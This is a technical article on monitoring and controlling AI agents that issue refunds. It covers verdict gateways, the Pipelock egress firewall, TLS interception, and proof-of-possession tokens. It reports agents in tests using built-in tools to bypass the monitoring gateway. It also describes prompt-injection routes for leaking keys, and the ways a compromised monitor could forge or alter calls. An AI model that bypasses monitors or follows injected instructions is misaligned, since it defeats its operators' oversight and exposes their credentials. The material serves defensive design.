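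The decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while a call to the model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. A gateway on another machine also adds a network trip, which would take too long to be included in the 0.03 milliseconds. Even with that trip, a fixed rule uses far less of a one-second limit than a monitor that has to consult a second language model.

### Shared keys let the gateway forge messages

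HMAC uses the same key to create a tag and to check it, so the gateway must hold every user's key. Anyone who controls the gateway can therefore forge a valid message from any user. *aiAuthZ* treats this mainly as a problem of proving who sent a message. The company running the gateway can rely on its records, but an outsider who suspects the company of forging a message cannot.

The problem is more serious if a third party runs the gateway. The vendor holds no Stripe key, so it is zero-custody in the sense used here, but it holds keys that let it pose as the shop's staff. If the shop's agent acts on any message with a valid tag, a thief who breaks into the vendor could write a refund request in the support manager's name and then approve the resulting call. The vendor's records would show that the manager asked for the refund.

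Public-key signatures would remove this power. Each user would sign with a private key that never leaves their device, and the gateway would hold only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. *aiAuthZ* recommends this extension for companies that need protection against the gateway's operator, though checks would be slower and keys would take more work to manage. For a monitor that an outside company runs, the tradeoff seems worthwhile, because an attacker who controlled the gateway could no longer start bad calls, though they could still approve them.

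Signatures don't protect the records against deletion. The gateway links its log entries with hashes, so changing one entry breaks the chain after it. But someone with full control could rewrite the whole chain. To detect this, the shop would need to regularly copy the latest hash to a place the vendor can't alter.

### Making sure that every call gets a check

A verdict only helps if the component that makes the call requests one every time. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform sends the query, so the customer relies on that platform rather than on the model's cooperation. With a separate gateway, the customer has to ensure that every call triggers a query. In tests of *aiAuthZ* with two agent programs, models that still had the programs' built-in tools used them to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway received no query.

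*aiAuthZ* includes a checker that examines an agent program's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the tools behind the gateway. Putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway gives stronger protection, because a tool that skips the check can't reach anything outside. This holds even if an update restores a built-in tool, whereas someone has to run the checker again after each change. Neither measure detects a series of calls that are each acceptable but harmful together, such as many small refunds to one customer. To detect these, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier calls.

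### Binding a verdict to one call

The call that runs should be the one the monitor approved, but Copilot Studio's interface doesn't enforce this. The monitor's reply can be as short as a single field set to "false", meaning "don't block", and it doesn't repeat the tool or the arguments. Copilot Studio matches the reply to its query and then has to run exactly the call described in the query. This is reasonable while one company's software does both jobs, but risky when a verdict passes between separate programs.

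A verdict is safer if it identifies the call it approves. For the $10 refund, the shop's server would write the tool name, charge identifier, amount and Stripe account in a fixed format and hash it to get h. The monitor would compute the same hash from the description it had checked, then sign a statement containing h, the word "allow", an expiry time and a random number. Before using the Stripe key, the server would check the signature and expiry time, and confirm that it hadn't already used that random number and that the request it was about to send still hashed to h.

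If a faulty or compromised component changed the amount from 1000 to 10000, the hashes would differ, and the server would not send the request. The expiry time stops anyone from saving an approval and using it after circumstances have changed, for example after the customer has reported a stolen card. The random number makes the approval valid only once. Without it, a program could send an approved $5 refund twice against the same $10.99 charge.

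Both sides have to use an identical format, because two descriptions of the same refund will produce different hashes if they list the fields in a different order. *aiAuthZ* sorts the fields and removes spaces in users' messages before it computes a tag. But the tag covers only the user's message, not the tool call that follows. In the default mode, the agent program receives the verdict and makes the call itself, so a compromised program could obtain approval for one refund and send a different one.

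Binding therefore needs a checker that the agent doesn't control, such as a shop-run server that holds the Stripe key. Binding also covers only what goes into the hash. If an agent has approval to email a file called "invoice.pdf" and someone replaces the file before the agent sends it, the name still matches. To detect the replacement, the server would have to hash the file's contents as well.

1Kosmos' *AI & Identity* extends this idea. In its example, an agent tries to place a $1,200 order, and company policy requires a person to approve anything over $400. Once the owner approves the order on a phone, the authorisation service issues a digital credential that is valid only for that order and agent, and only for a limited time. The agent presents it to the purchasing system. These restrictions limit what a thief could do with a stolen approval. But if the purchasing system accepted the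 approval alone, the service that issues approvals could authorise orders by itself and would no longer be a zero-custody monitor. The purchasing system should therefore also require the company's own credential.

### Older authorisation services

Envoy, a widely used proxy, already separates the decision from the request. One of its filters holds a web request while a separate service decides whether to allow it. Envoy's *External Authorization* states that the service has 200 milliseconds to answer by default, compared with one second in Copilot Studio, and that Envoy returns an error to the caller if the service refuses. If the service fails, Envoy blocks the request unless the operator has turned on a setting to let it through, whereas Copilot Studio continues by default.

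Envoy also holds the real request, so the approved request is less likely to differ from the one that goes out. However, a later step in the proxy can still send the request to a different destination after the check, and Envoy's documentation warns that this can let a request bypass authorisation altogether.

These services often need the caller's credential, because their usual job is to establish who is calling. Envoy's *Authorization Service* describes a service that reads the Authorization header, the standard place for a credential in a web request, and has Envoy remove it before passing the request on. Products differ in what they forward to these services by default. An older version of Envoy's interface for HTTP services automatically includes the host, method, path and content length. Higress' *External Authentication* describes a similar filter for another gateway, and that filter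 also sends the Authorization header automatically.

Stripe's sample refund request carries the shop's API key in that header. If the shop used Higress with an outside company's decision service, the company would receive the key with every refund request, even though the request never passed through its servers. The default settings may also leave out the information a monitor needs most. The refund amount is in the request body, which Envoy sends only if the operator enables this, and one of Envoy's sample configurations sends at most the first 1,024 bytes.

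Operators can correct both problems. HashiCorp's *External authorization extension configuration reference* lists one setting for the headers that Envoy may forward and another for those it must never forward. To use Envoy with a zero-custody monitor, the shop would add the Authorization header to the never-forward list and turn on body forwarding, with a size limit large enough for a complete refund request.

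## Monitors that inspect traffic in the request path without storing keys

A verdict service can work without the Authorization header, but a proxy that carries the refund request has to pass that header on, because Stripe won't issue a refund without the key. With Pipelock, an open-source firewall that Joshua Waldrep develops for AI agents, the agent holds the shop's credentials but can reach the network only through the firewall, which has no credentials of its own. A manipulated agent can therefore send the key to an attacker only if the request gets past the firewall's checks.

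The shop runs Pipelock on its own machines, so Waldrep receives none of its traffic. The design still matters for third-party monitors, because the software would have the same access to keys if another company ran it for the shop.

### A refund through Pipelock

Suppose the shop keeps its Stripe key where the agent program can read it, and network rules leave the program no exit except Pipelock. According to Pipelock's *Configuration Reference*, the $10 refund then takes this path:

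1. The agent program attaches the key to the refund request and asks Pipelock for a connection to Stripe's server.
2. Pipelock checks the server's name against its rules. In strict mode, it allows only the sites on a list. In balanced mode, which is the default, it allows any site that its rules don't block.
3. If TLS interception is off, Pipelock connects to Stripe and copies encrypted data in both directions. The agent program sets up TLS with Stripe itself, through this tunnel.
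4. If interception is on, Pipelock answers in Stripe's place. It decrypts the request, scans the headers and body, and sends the request to Stripe over a second TLS connection.
5. Stripe's reply returns the same way. With interception on, Pipelock scans the reply for prompt injections before the agent program receives it.

### What keeps the agent off the network

Agent programs usually find a proxy through the HTTPS_PROXY environment variable. Pipelock's *Deployment Recipes* calls this variable "a convenience, not a security boundary", because a program can ignore it and connect directly. Something outside the agent's control has to block direct connections.

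On a single machine, the shop can put the agent in a container whose network has no gateway to the internet. Pipelock runs in a second container, attached to both that network and an ordinary one. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod share a network address. Pipelock can run in its own pod, with a network rule that lets the agent's pod reach only Pipelock. Putting both in one pod is easier but much less secure. Kubernetes applies network rules to whole pods, so the agent could reach every destination that Pipelock can.

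On an ordinary Linux computer, the kernel can filter traffic by user account. Waldrep, in *The Three-UID Containment Pattern for AI Agents on Linux*, explains why the user, the agent and the firewall each need a separate account. If the agent shares the firewall's account, the kernel can't tell their traffic apart and has to let both out. If it shares the user's account, it gets the same internet access as the user's browser. Waldrep's rules allow the agent's account only connections within the machine, including the one to Pipelock, and drop all its other traffic. The sample Linux rules in the deployment guide block only the two standard web ports, so Waldrep's are the better ones to copy.

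Separate accounts also keep the agent away from the firewall's files. By default, Pipelock stores its private key for TLS interception in the home directory of the user who runs it, where an agent under the same account could probably read it.

Waldrep recommends testing the boundary after installation. A direct connection from the agent's account should fail, and the same connection through Pipelock should succeed.

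In Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, he argues for putting the monitor outside the agent because most agent-security tools are code libraries or wrappers that the agent has to call, so a manipulated agent can skip them. Some models bypassed the gateway in the tests of *aiAuthZ*, which supports his point. An article published by CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, describes a similar boundary built from the web server NGINX and Linux firewall rules. Its author acknowledges that limiting where an agent can connect doesn't make its decisions correct, and that the proxy is one more component to secure.

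### What Pipelock scans and when it blocks

Pipelock scans outgoing traffic mainly for secrets. It checks web addresses before looking up the site's name, since the lookup itself could reveal a secret. It scans incoming traffic for prompt injections. It also checks MCP servers' tool descriptions for hidden instructions and for changes partway through a session.

According to Help Net Security, Pipelock fails closed on timeouts, parsing errors, oversized messages and compressed content it can't scan. The default limit for a request body or a decrypted reply is 5 MB. If Pipelock stops, an agent with no other route can't issue refunds until Pipelock restarts.

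Pipelock fails closed on content it can't read. When it flags content it can read, the response depends on the settings, many of which only produce a warning. In the April 2026 configuration guide, scanning of request bodies and headers is off by default, and once turned on, its action is "warn" unless the operator changes it to "block". According to the same guide, leaving the header-scanning line out of the configuration file turns header scanning off, even though the listed default is on.

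Later versions are stricter. According to its introduction on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, version 3.7.0 blocks requests whose bodies match a core set of secret patterns, even if the operator has chosen warnings elsewhere. The general-purpose preset still only warns about many other findings.

False alarms, however, give operators a reason to block less. The Mintlify-hosted documentation for Sure, an application that can run with Pipelock, advises users to switch to audit mode if the firewall blocks legitimate requests. In audit mode, most rules only write to a log. An operator who did this because of one bad rule would lose most of the blocking, even though they could have made an exception for that rule alone.

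### How far "no secrets" is true

An older introduction to the project, titled *Pipelock*, labels the firewall "NO secrets". The version 3.7.0 diagram labels it "No agent secrets", which is more accurate because Pipelock holds its own secrets, including the private key for interception and another for signing its records.

Pipelock's interception is off by default, according to its *Security Policy*, and security then comes "from capability separation, not inspection". In this mode, the firewall neither holds the Stripe key nor can read it in transit. But it also can't distinguish a $10 refund from a $10,000 one, or detect a key inside an encrypted message to another permitted site.

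With interception on, Pipelock reads the entire request, including the Authorization header. It needs this access to recognise keys for one of its most useful checks, which in version 3.7.0 blocks a service's key from going anywhere except to the service that issued it. The built-in patterns include Stripe keys, but the shop should still test that an ordinary refund gets through.

In this mode, keys pass through Pipelock but are not stored there, so an attacker who breaks into the firewall won't find the Stripe key waiting. However, the attacker can copy it from the header of the next refund request, and at a thousand refunds a day, one passes every 86 seconds on average. Not storing keys therefore does little to protect a key in constant use, though it does protect keys the agent seldom uses. The attacker could also change requests and replies in transit.

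Some optional features give the firewall more than transit access:

- An operator can supply a file of real secrets so that Pipelock can search for exact copies. Pipelock then stores usable keys, and an outside company running it this way would no longer be operating a zero-custody monitor.
- By default, Pipelock reads the environment variables of its own process when it starts and looks for their values in traffic. If the shop starts it in the same environment as the agent, it loads the agent's keys.
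- Pipelock can start a local MCP server and inspect the messages to and from it. Such a server normally takes its credentials from its environment, so they probably pass through Pipelock's process on the way.
- A feature for finding secrets spread over several requests keeps outgoing text for five minutes. The stored text includes message bodies and MCP arguments, so for those five minutes the firewall has custody of any credential in them. The feature is off by default, and its documentation doesn't list headers among the stored text.

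The shop can also plant a canary token, a fake secret that no legitimate request would contain. If the token appears in outgoing traffic, something is leaking the agent's secrets, and Pipelock can detect the leak without holding a real key.

Pipelock can pass traffic to listed sites through unread, and its documentation recommends listing the companies that host the language model. The shop could add Stripe to the list and still decrypt traffic to other sites, such as its helpdesk. Pipelock would then read the Stripe key only if the agent sent it to a site other than Stripe. The shop would have to check refund amounts another way, for example with a verdict service or Stripe's own approval rules.

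### The interception certificate

TLS normally prevents a proxy from answering in Stripe's place. Stripe's server has to present a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to its web address. The agent program accepts the certificate only if the signature comes from a certificate authority it trusts.

To get around this, Pipelock creates its own certificate authority, and the shop configures the agent's machine to trust it. When the agent program connects to Stripe, Pipelock makes a certificate for Stripe's address, signs it with the authority's private key, and presents it to the agent. These certificates are valid for 24 hours by default. The private key stays with the firewall, and the agent receives only the authority's public certificate.

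That private key is a new secret, and in one respect it is more dangerous than the Stripe key. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), which describes a different proxy that intercepts traffic on the user's own machine, points out that a thief with such a key can impersonate any site, including sites the user never routes through the proxy. The thief still has to get between the victim and the site, which is difficult when the victim is an agent that can reach only Pipelock but much easier when it is an employee's laptop on a café network.

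The shop should therefore limit which programs trust the new authority. Following the deployment guide on an ordinary computer adds the authority to the system's trust store, so most applications, including browsers, accept it. Waldrep's three-account set-up instead names the certificate in the agent's own environment, so a stolen key would be useless against other users of the machine. Some applications accept only certificates they already know and refuse Pipelock's, so the shop has to exempt their traffic from interception.

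### What earlier interception products did to security

Interception also leaves Pipelock to check Stripe's identity, because the agent program can verify only its connection to Pipelock. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns in its alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* that clients cannot independently validate the connection beyond the proxy. If Pipelock accepted a false certificate for Stripe, the agent would send its key to an impostor without any warning.

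Companies have intercepted employees' web traffic for years, often with poor results. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues found in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017) that websites can detect this interception. Every browser opens a TLS connection with a characteristic list of options. If a request is labelled as coming from Firefox but arrives with a list that doesn't match Firefox's, a proxy has probably replaced the connection. They applied this test to nearly eight billion connections over one week, then graded each intercepted connection by comparing the options it offered with those of the original browser.

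| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular e-commerce sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare's network (US) | 10.9% | 54% |

Interception slightly improved some connections from older browsers. Network appliances did especially badly: they made 62% of the connections they handled less secure, and 58% had flaws severe enough for an attacker to intercept them later. The researchers also tested 12 corporate appliances directly. With default settings, 11 exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws such as checking certificates incorrectly.

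*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) reports similar problems. Four appliances didn't check certificates at all, and 11 accepted certificates signed with MD5, an algorithm that researchers had broken years earlier. Three came with certificates pre-generated by the manufacturer, which can leave many customers with the same private key. Pipelock avoids sharing keys because each installation generates its own. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) describes an overwhelming consensus that interception significantly weakens TLS connections. It also describes a modified form of TLS in which every proxy on the path reports its security settings to the client, but ordinary services such as Stripe would have to support it.

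More recent measurements don't show whether interception products have improved. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers*, studied 259.3 million connections on a university network and found that certificates from private authorities often came with unnecessary extra certificates, which caused some programs to accept them and others to reject them. But they examined how organisations use such certificates and did not grade interception products.

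Pipelock is newer software doing a narrower job, so the old percentages are not an estimate for it, but they are a good reason to test its second connection. The shop can do this by having the agent request a site with an expired or false certificate and confirming that Pipelock refuses to connect.

### What pattern matching can recognise

Pipelock 3.7.0 has 65 built-in patterns for secrets. Many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to find. Payment card numbers have no such prefix, but their last digit is calculated from the others. Checking that digit rejects about 90% of the random numbers that would otherwise look like cards, according to Pipelock's documentation.

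To detect secrets without a known format, Pipelock measures how random text looks using Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the text's characters that are character i. A string of identical characters scores 0, and one that uses 16 different characters equally often scores 4. English text scores between 3.5 and 4, and encrypted data at least 5.5. The default threshold for parts of a URL is 4.5, so commit hashes, which score about 4, get through. A lower threshold would catch more secrets but block more ordinary requests.

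Neither method can find a secret that looks like ordinary text, such as a password made of common words. In *What Pipelock Inspects, And What Tool Policy Inspects Instead*, Waldrep adds that the scanner doesn't read text inside images or transcribe audio, and that simple text extraction would miss much of what a PDF can contain. For these cases, he relies on rules about tools. For instance, a rule could stop the agent from taking a screenshot of a sensitive page, because the page's address is text, unlike the screenshot.

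The same limits apply to prompt injections. The 34 patterns for incoming text match phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. A ticket claiming that a supervisor has approved twenty refunds contains no such phrase and reads like normal business correspondence. Checking the claim requires information from outside the ticket.

Pipelock also uses the patterns for redaction. Before a message leaves, it can replace a recognised secret in the message body or a tool argument with a label that names the type of secret. Its signed records list how many secrets of each type it replaced, but not the secrets themselves, and it redacts its longer activity log as well. This is safer than logging everything and cleaning up later, since the log never contains the recognised secrets. But a password that the scanner misses could go out with the message and also end up in the log, if the log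 includes that part of the request. The shop should therefore restrict access to the log even with redaction on.

Pipelock's introduction acknowledges that a valid signature on these records proves what the firewall's operator recorded but not that the operator was honest, because the operator holds the signing key.

### The developer's test results

All the published figures for how well Pipelock works come from Waldrep, who also wrote the benchmark of 151 cases, including 37 harmless requests that a firewall should allow. *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn* reports that version 2.1.2 blocked 96.2% of the attacks that applied to it and none of the harmless requests. No other product had submitted results for comparison.

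Pipelock blocked only four of the eight attacks that hid a secret in a request body and 80% of those that hid one in headers, and both places matter for a refund agent. These categories are small, and Waldrep planned to fix both problems. According to the 3.7.0 documentation, the project still runs the benchmark regularly but doesn't publish a score automatically.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that Pipelock could stop an attacker who has studied it, because the test cases are public and fixed, and the developer can correct each failure before the next run. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes Pipelock in a survey of related tools but doesn't test it. As of May 2026, the Pipelock project had published no security advisories, which could mean either that the code is sound or that few outsiders had examined it.

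### The key stays with the agent

Pipelock leaves the key with the agent because the agent program makes the request. Installing the firewall therefore doesn't require moving keys or rewriting tools, and the firewall doesn't store credentials. However, a prompt injection can still get the agent to read the key and try to send it out.

The firewall then has to catch both bad refunds and leaked copies of the key. If it misses one bad refund, the shop loses the value of that refund, but if it misses one copy of the key, the thief can use the key without going through the agent or Pipelock.

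*Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) goes too far in concluding that isolating an agent and screening its requests don't matter once it can read an API key. A stolen key is useless to an attacker who can't receive it. For example, a refund agent may need to reach only Stripe, the helpdesk and the model's host, and Pipelock's strict mode would block every other site. But the helpdesk sends messages to customers, and the attacker may be one of them, so Pipelock would still have to recognise the key in a reply to a ticket.

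Other designs take the key away from the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which an audit found 12 API keys in a startup file on an agent's machine. The system moved the credentials into a separate container that attaches them to requests, and it limits each agent to approved sites. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), tool servers hold the credentials, and the agent can reach them only through a gateway. Exceptional tasks that need wider internet access go through a proxy that inspects the traffic. Both designs still restrict the network because an agent without keys can leak customers' data, but a message that the monitor misses can no longer leak the key to the shop's account.

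The shop could also keep Pipelock and change what the agent holds. It could use a sender-constrained credential, so that a leaked copy would not work without a private key that stays with the shop. Or it could put a broker behind the firewall, so that the agent would have only a placeholder to leak.

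## Credentials that a monitor can see but cannot reuse

A monitor that decrypts the shop's refund requests can read any credential they carry, and a thief who controls the monitor can copy it. The shop can make that copy nearly useless by having each request carry one of three things: a placeholder that a credential broker later replaces with the real key, a credential that also needs a private key the monitor never receives, or a credential that permits very little and soon expires. The monitor still reads the customer's data in all three designs.

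### Putting the monitor before the broker

Suppose a third party runs the monitor, and the shop runs a broker on its own network. The $10 refund passes through both:

1. The agent program builds the usual request, with a placeholder where the Stripe key would go, and sends it to the monitor.
2. The monitor decrypts the request and reads the charge, the amount and the placeholder. If it approves the refund, it sends the request to the broker over a second encrypted connection.
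3. The broker confirms that the request came from the monitor and that the shop's own rules allow it. It then swaps the placeholder for the real key and sends the request to Stripe over a third connection.
4. Stripe issues the refund and replies to the broker, which removes any secrets it recognises.
5. The broker returns the reply to the monitor, which checks it for prompt injections and passes it to the agent program.

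The monitor has to sit between the agent and the broker, because if it sat between the broker and Stripe, it would see the real key. Network rules have to enforce this order by letting the agent reach only the monitor and letting only the monitor reach the broker. Otherwise, the agent could contact the broker directly, and the broker would attach the key to a request the monitor hadn't checked.

If the monitor runs in the vendor's cloud, each refund request leaves the shop's network, comes back to the broker and leaves again. This adds delay, and the broker needs an endpoint that the vendor can reach. The shop could avoid both problems by having the broker query a verdict service before attaching the key.

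Like any token that a broker accepts, the placeholder can still be misused. Until the shop cuts the connection, a thief who controls the monitor can use it to send new refund requests within the broker's rules, and the broker can't tell them from approved ones. Obot, which sells a gateway of this kind, points out in *MCP Token Security* that revoking the stand-in token ends access immediately. The shop wouldn't have to replace its Stripe key.

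### Secrets that come back in a reply

Stripe's reply to a refund contains no key, but some other replies contain working secrets, which the monitor would receive even though the request carried only a placeholder. When a program requests an OAuth token, the reply includes the new access token and often a refresh token, which the program can later exchange for more access tokens. A service that creates an API key usually shows it in the reply. Some services return download links that work for anyone who has them.

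The broker should therefore request tokens itself, over a connection that doesn't pass through the monitor. It can refuse calls that create keys, or store the new key and give the agent another placeholder.

Services sometimes repeat part of a request in an error message, and that part could include the key. The broker has the key it attached, so it can search the reply for a copy. But Stripe's sample refund request sends the key as the username of an HTTP login, which encodes it in a format called Base64. A search for the plain key would miss the encoded one, so the broker has to look for both.

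A broker can also leak the real key by replacing the placeholder wherever it appears. Stripe lets customers attach notes to a refund and includes them in its reply. A manipulated agent could write the placeholder in a note, the broker would replace it with the real key, and the reply would carry the key past the monitor and back to the agent. To prevent this, the broker should replace the placeholder only in the credential header, and only in requests to Stripe.

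### DPoP, field by field

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) makes OAuth tokens sender-constrained, meaning that a token works only together with a private key the rightful sender keeps. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an internet standard, RFC 9449.

The agent program first creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token from the authorisation server, it proves that it has the private key, and the server ties the token to a hash of the public key. The program then sends the token in one header of every request and a short signed statement, called a proof, in another, without ever sending the private key.

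Imagine a payment service that works like Stripe but accepts DPoP. The proof for the $10 refund would contain these fields:

| Field | Content | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| typ | The label "dpop+jwt" | The statement is a DPoP proof, not something the program signed for another purpose |
| alg | The signature algorithm | It is a public-key algorithm that the service accepts |
| jwk | The agent program's public key | It verifies the signature and matches the key tied to the token |
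| jti | A random identifier | The service hasn't already accepted this proof (optional) |
| htm | The HTTP method, here POST | It matches the request |
| htu | The address for refunds, without any query | It matches the request |
| iat | The time of signing | The proof is recent |
| ath | A SHA-256 hash of the token | It matches the token in the request |
| nonce | An unpredictable value from the service, if it uses them | It matches a value the service recently supplied |

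The ath field stops someone from pairing a proof with a different token. Without it, a thief could take a proof that the program signed for one customer's account and use it with another account's token, if both tokens were tied to the same key.

The nonce stops people from preparing proofs in advance. Without it, someone who briefly controls the agent program could sign a batch of proofs with future dates, then use them from another computer along with the token. A prompt injection could do this if the agent can run code that uses the signing key. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it wouldn't help, because the attacker needs only the signatures. For services that don't use nonces, Fett and colleagues recommend issuing short-lived tokens, since each proof works with only one token.

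### What a copied proof still allows

A thief who copies the token and the proof from the monitor can't use them at another address, because the htu field wouldn't match, and can't sign a new proof. But the thief can resend the same proof to the same address until the proof is too old, which should take seconds or minutes. The service can prevent this by rejecting any jti value it has already recorded, although Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible when several servers behind one address don't share their records.

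Remembering the identifiers doesn't protect the service from a compromised monitor in the request path. The monitor can hold back the original refund request and send an altered one with the same proof. The service has never received that identifier, so it accepts the altered request.

This works because the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple and rely on TLS to protect it. TLS can't protect the body from a monitor that decrypts the traffic.

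The gap is serious for refunds because Stripe receives all refund requests at one address, with the charge and the amount in the body. A proof for a $10 refund would be equally valid for a $400 refund on someone else's order. The problem is worse with MCP, where a server normally receives every tool call at a single address, so the proof from an order lookup could accompany a refund if the token allowed both.

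DPoP therefore prevents reuse elsewhere but doesn't protect the content. A thief has to stay inside the monitor and work with the agent's live traffic, and loses that access when the shop disconnects the monitor. With a plain API key, the thief could leave after a single refund and use the key for months.

Even this protection works only if the service checks for the proof. A service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, without any proof. A service that supports both kinds must reject a DPoP token sent as a bearer token. The shop can test this by sending a token without its proof.

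### Certificate-bound tokens conflict with interception

RFC 8705, an IETF standard, instead ties the token to the client's TLS certificate. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too and proves that it has the matching private key. The agent program does this when it requests a token, and the authorisation server links the token to a hash of the certificate. The program must then use the same certificate on every connection where it uses the token. The service refuses any request if the certificate doesn't match the hash.

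The program can create the certificate itself, because the service only needs to check that the client using the token is the one that obtained it. Replacing the certificate invalidates the token, so the program has to request a new token.

A copy of the token is useless without the private key. The client proves it holds the key while setting up the connection, so there is no separate proof to copy. If a monitor relays the encrypted traffic without reading it, a thief who controls the monitor can delay or block a refund but can't change it.

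However, the refund fails if the monitor decrypts the traffic, because the monitor then has to open its own connection to the service and can't present the agent program's certificate without the private key. The shop could give the monitor that key, or arrange for tokens tied to the monitor's own certificate. Either way, the monitor would hold everything it needed to issue refunds and would no longer be zero-custody.

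RFC 8705 lets a service end the TLS connection at a load balancer or another intermediary of its choice, but the service must then find a secure way to pass on the certificate details. A monitor that the shop chose can't take this role without the service's cooperation.

The shop can still use certificate-bound tokens and inspect traffic if it puts the monitor in front of a broker that holds the certificate. It could also leave the connection uninspected and send a description of each refund to a verdict service.

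### Signing the amount

HTTP Message Signatures, standardised as RFC 9421, let a sender choose which parts of a request to sign. To protect the body, the sender hashes it and puts the result in a header called Content-Digest, which Pardue (2023) describes as a way to protect the integrity of a message's content. The digest alone wouldn't stop a compromised monitor, which could change the amount and compute a new digest. The sender therefore signs the digest as well:

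1. The agent program hashes the body of the refund request, including the charge identifier and the amount of 1000 cents.
2. It signs the digest together with the method, the address, the credential header, the current time, an expiry time and a random number.
3. The service hashes the body it received and compares the result with the digest. It then checks the signature and the expiry time, and confirms that it hasn't already accepted the random number.

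A changed amount would no longer match the digest, as with a signed verdict that includes a hash of the call. If the monitor also replaced the digest, the signature would fail. The monitor could still send an exact copy of the request, but the service would accept only one copy. The monitor could also read the refund, since "Signatures do not provide confidentiality", in the words of a heading in the IETF standard.

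A monitor can still change anything the sender leaves out of the signature. If the signature doesn't cover the credential header, for example, the monitor could substitute another token. According to OpenLink Software's *HTTP Message Signatures*, the client and the server have to agree in advance on which parts to sign, which algorithms to use and how to identify keys. A payment service should require the digest and refuse unsigned requests. Otherwise, someone with a copied bearer token could leave out the signature.

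Signing the body also prevents a monitor from making helpful changes. Pipelock can replace a secret in a message with a label, but doing so would invalidate the signature, so a monitor could only allow or block the whole request. The service also needs to sign its reply. Otherwise, a compromised monitor could add instructions to the reply before the model reads it.

| What the monitor copies | Can a thief use it from another computer? | Can the monitor alter a refund? | Can the monitor read the traffic? |
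|---|---|---|---|
| API key or bearer token | Yes, until it expires or the owner cancels it | Yes | Yes |
| Placeholder | Only if the thief can reach the broker | Yes, within the broker's rules | Yes |
| DPoP token and proof | Briefly, at the same address | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate-bound token | No | No | No |
| Signed request with a digest | Only as an exact copy that arrives first | No | Yes |

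### MCP's ban on forwarding tokens

Some rules limit where a copied token works. For instance, MCP servers may not accept tokens meant for another service or forward a client's token to one. In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also requires a client requesting a token to name the server it will use the token with. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that the token for any service behind that server must come from that service's own authorisation server.

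The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban on token passthrough. If a client's token also worked at the service behind the MCP server, the client could call that service directly and avoid the server's rate limits and checks. The service's logs might show the wrong caller for a request. And someone who stole a token by breaking into one service could use it at every other service that accepted it.

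The ban's effect on what a monitor sees depends on where the monitor sits. Suppose the shop runs its own MCP server, which holds a Stripe key, and a monitor inspects the traffic between the agent and that server. The monitor sees a token that works only at the shop's server and never sees the Stripe key. Following the ban gives the shop the same protection that a placeholder and a broker would.

The ban makes zero custody harder when the monitor is itself an MCP server, as many gateways are. Such a gateway needs its own credential for Stripe's server, so a vendor that follows the specification ends up holding its customers' credentials. A monitor that only relays web traffic is not the token's intended recipient, so the rule doesn't seem to apply to it. Such a monitor avoids custody, but it still has transit access to a token that works at the destination.

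The MCP specification doesn't define how a server should get permission to act for a user at the next service. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), every company that connects its systems this way is improvising, and developers have asked for explicit support for token exchange. In *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, peteski22 (2025) complained of the same gap in an earlier version of the specification and found that even official servers couldn't follow the recommended practice.

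### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Token exchange can fill this gap. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a standard way for a program to exchange one token for another at an authorisation server. The new token can have a different audience (the service that should accept it) and a narrower scope (the actions it permits).

Suppose a component on the shop's network holds a token that can read orders and issue refunds. Before a refund, the component exchanges that token for one that works only at the payment service, only for refunds and only for ten minutes. The agent program uses the new token, which is the only one the monitor sees. The exchange request has to bypass the monitor because it carries the broad token.

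AuthHero's *RFC 8693* describes an implementation that adds a field identifying the program that made the exchange. This helps an investigator distinguish what a user did from what a program did for that user. Other implementations may differ. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* warns that the standard leaves out details that a secure implementation needs, so the shop would have to check, for instance, which programs may exchange which tokens.

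An audience limit doesn't stop a thief from using a copied refund token at the payment service, since that is the token's intended audience. The limit also depends on the authorisation server, which might ignore the intended server that MCP clients have to name. Fett and colleagues report that many deployments have found audience limits too cumbersome, which is one of their arguments for DPoP.

Scopes can also grow during a task. When a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server refuses a call because the token lacks permission, the client can request a new token. MCP requires this request to combine the scopes the client has already asked for with the ones it now needs. An agent that starts by reading orders and later issues a refund will therefore have a token for both, so a token stolen late in the task gives a thief more access than one stolen at the start.

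### What a copy is worth

Suppose a thief copies a credential and uses it to issue one refund every ten seconds. The average refund is $80, and the shop takes 12 hours to notice. We can use these invented figures to compare two credentials.

With a permanent key restricted to refunds, the thief can issue 4,320 refunds worth $345,600. A full secret key could cost the shop more, since it also allows payouts.

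With a ten-minute token limited to refunds under $50, the thief can issue at most 60 refunds, worth less than $3,000 in total, which is at least 115 times less. Most of the difference comes from the short lifetime, which cuts the number of refunds by a factor of 72. The $50 limit cuts the value of each refund by a factor of only 1.6.

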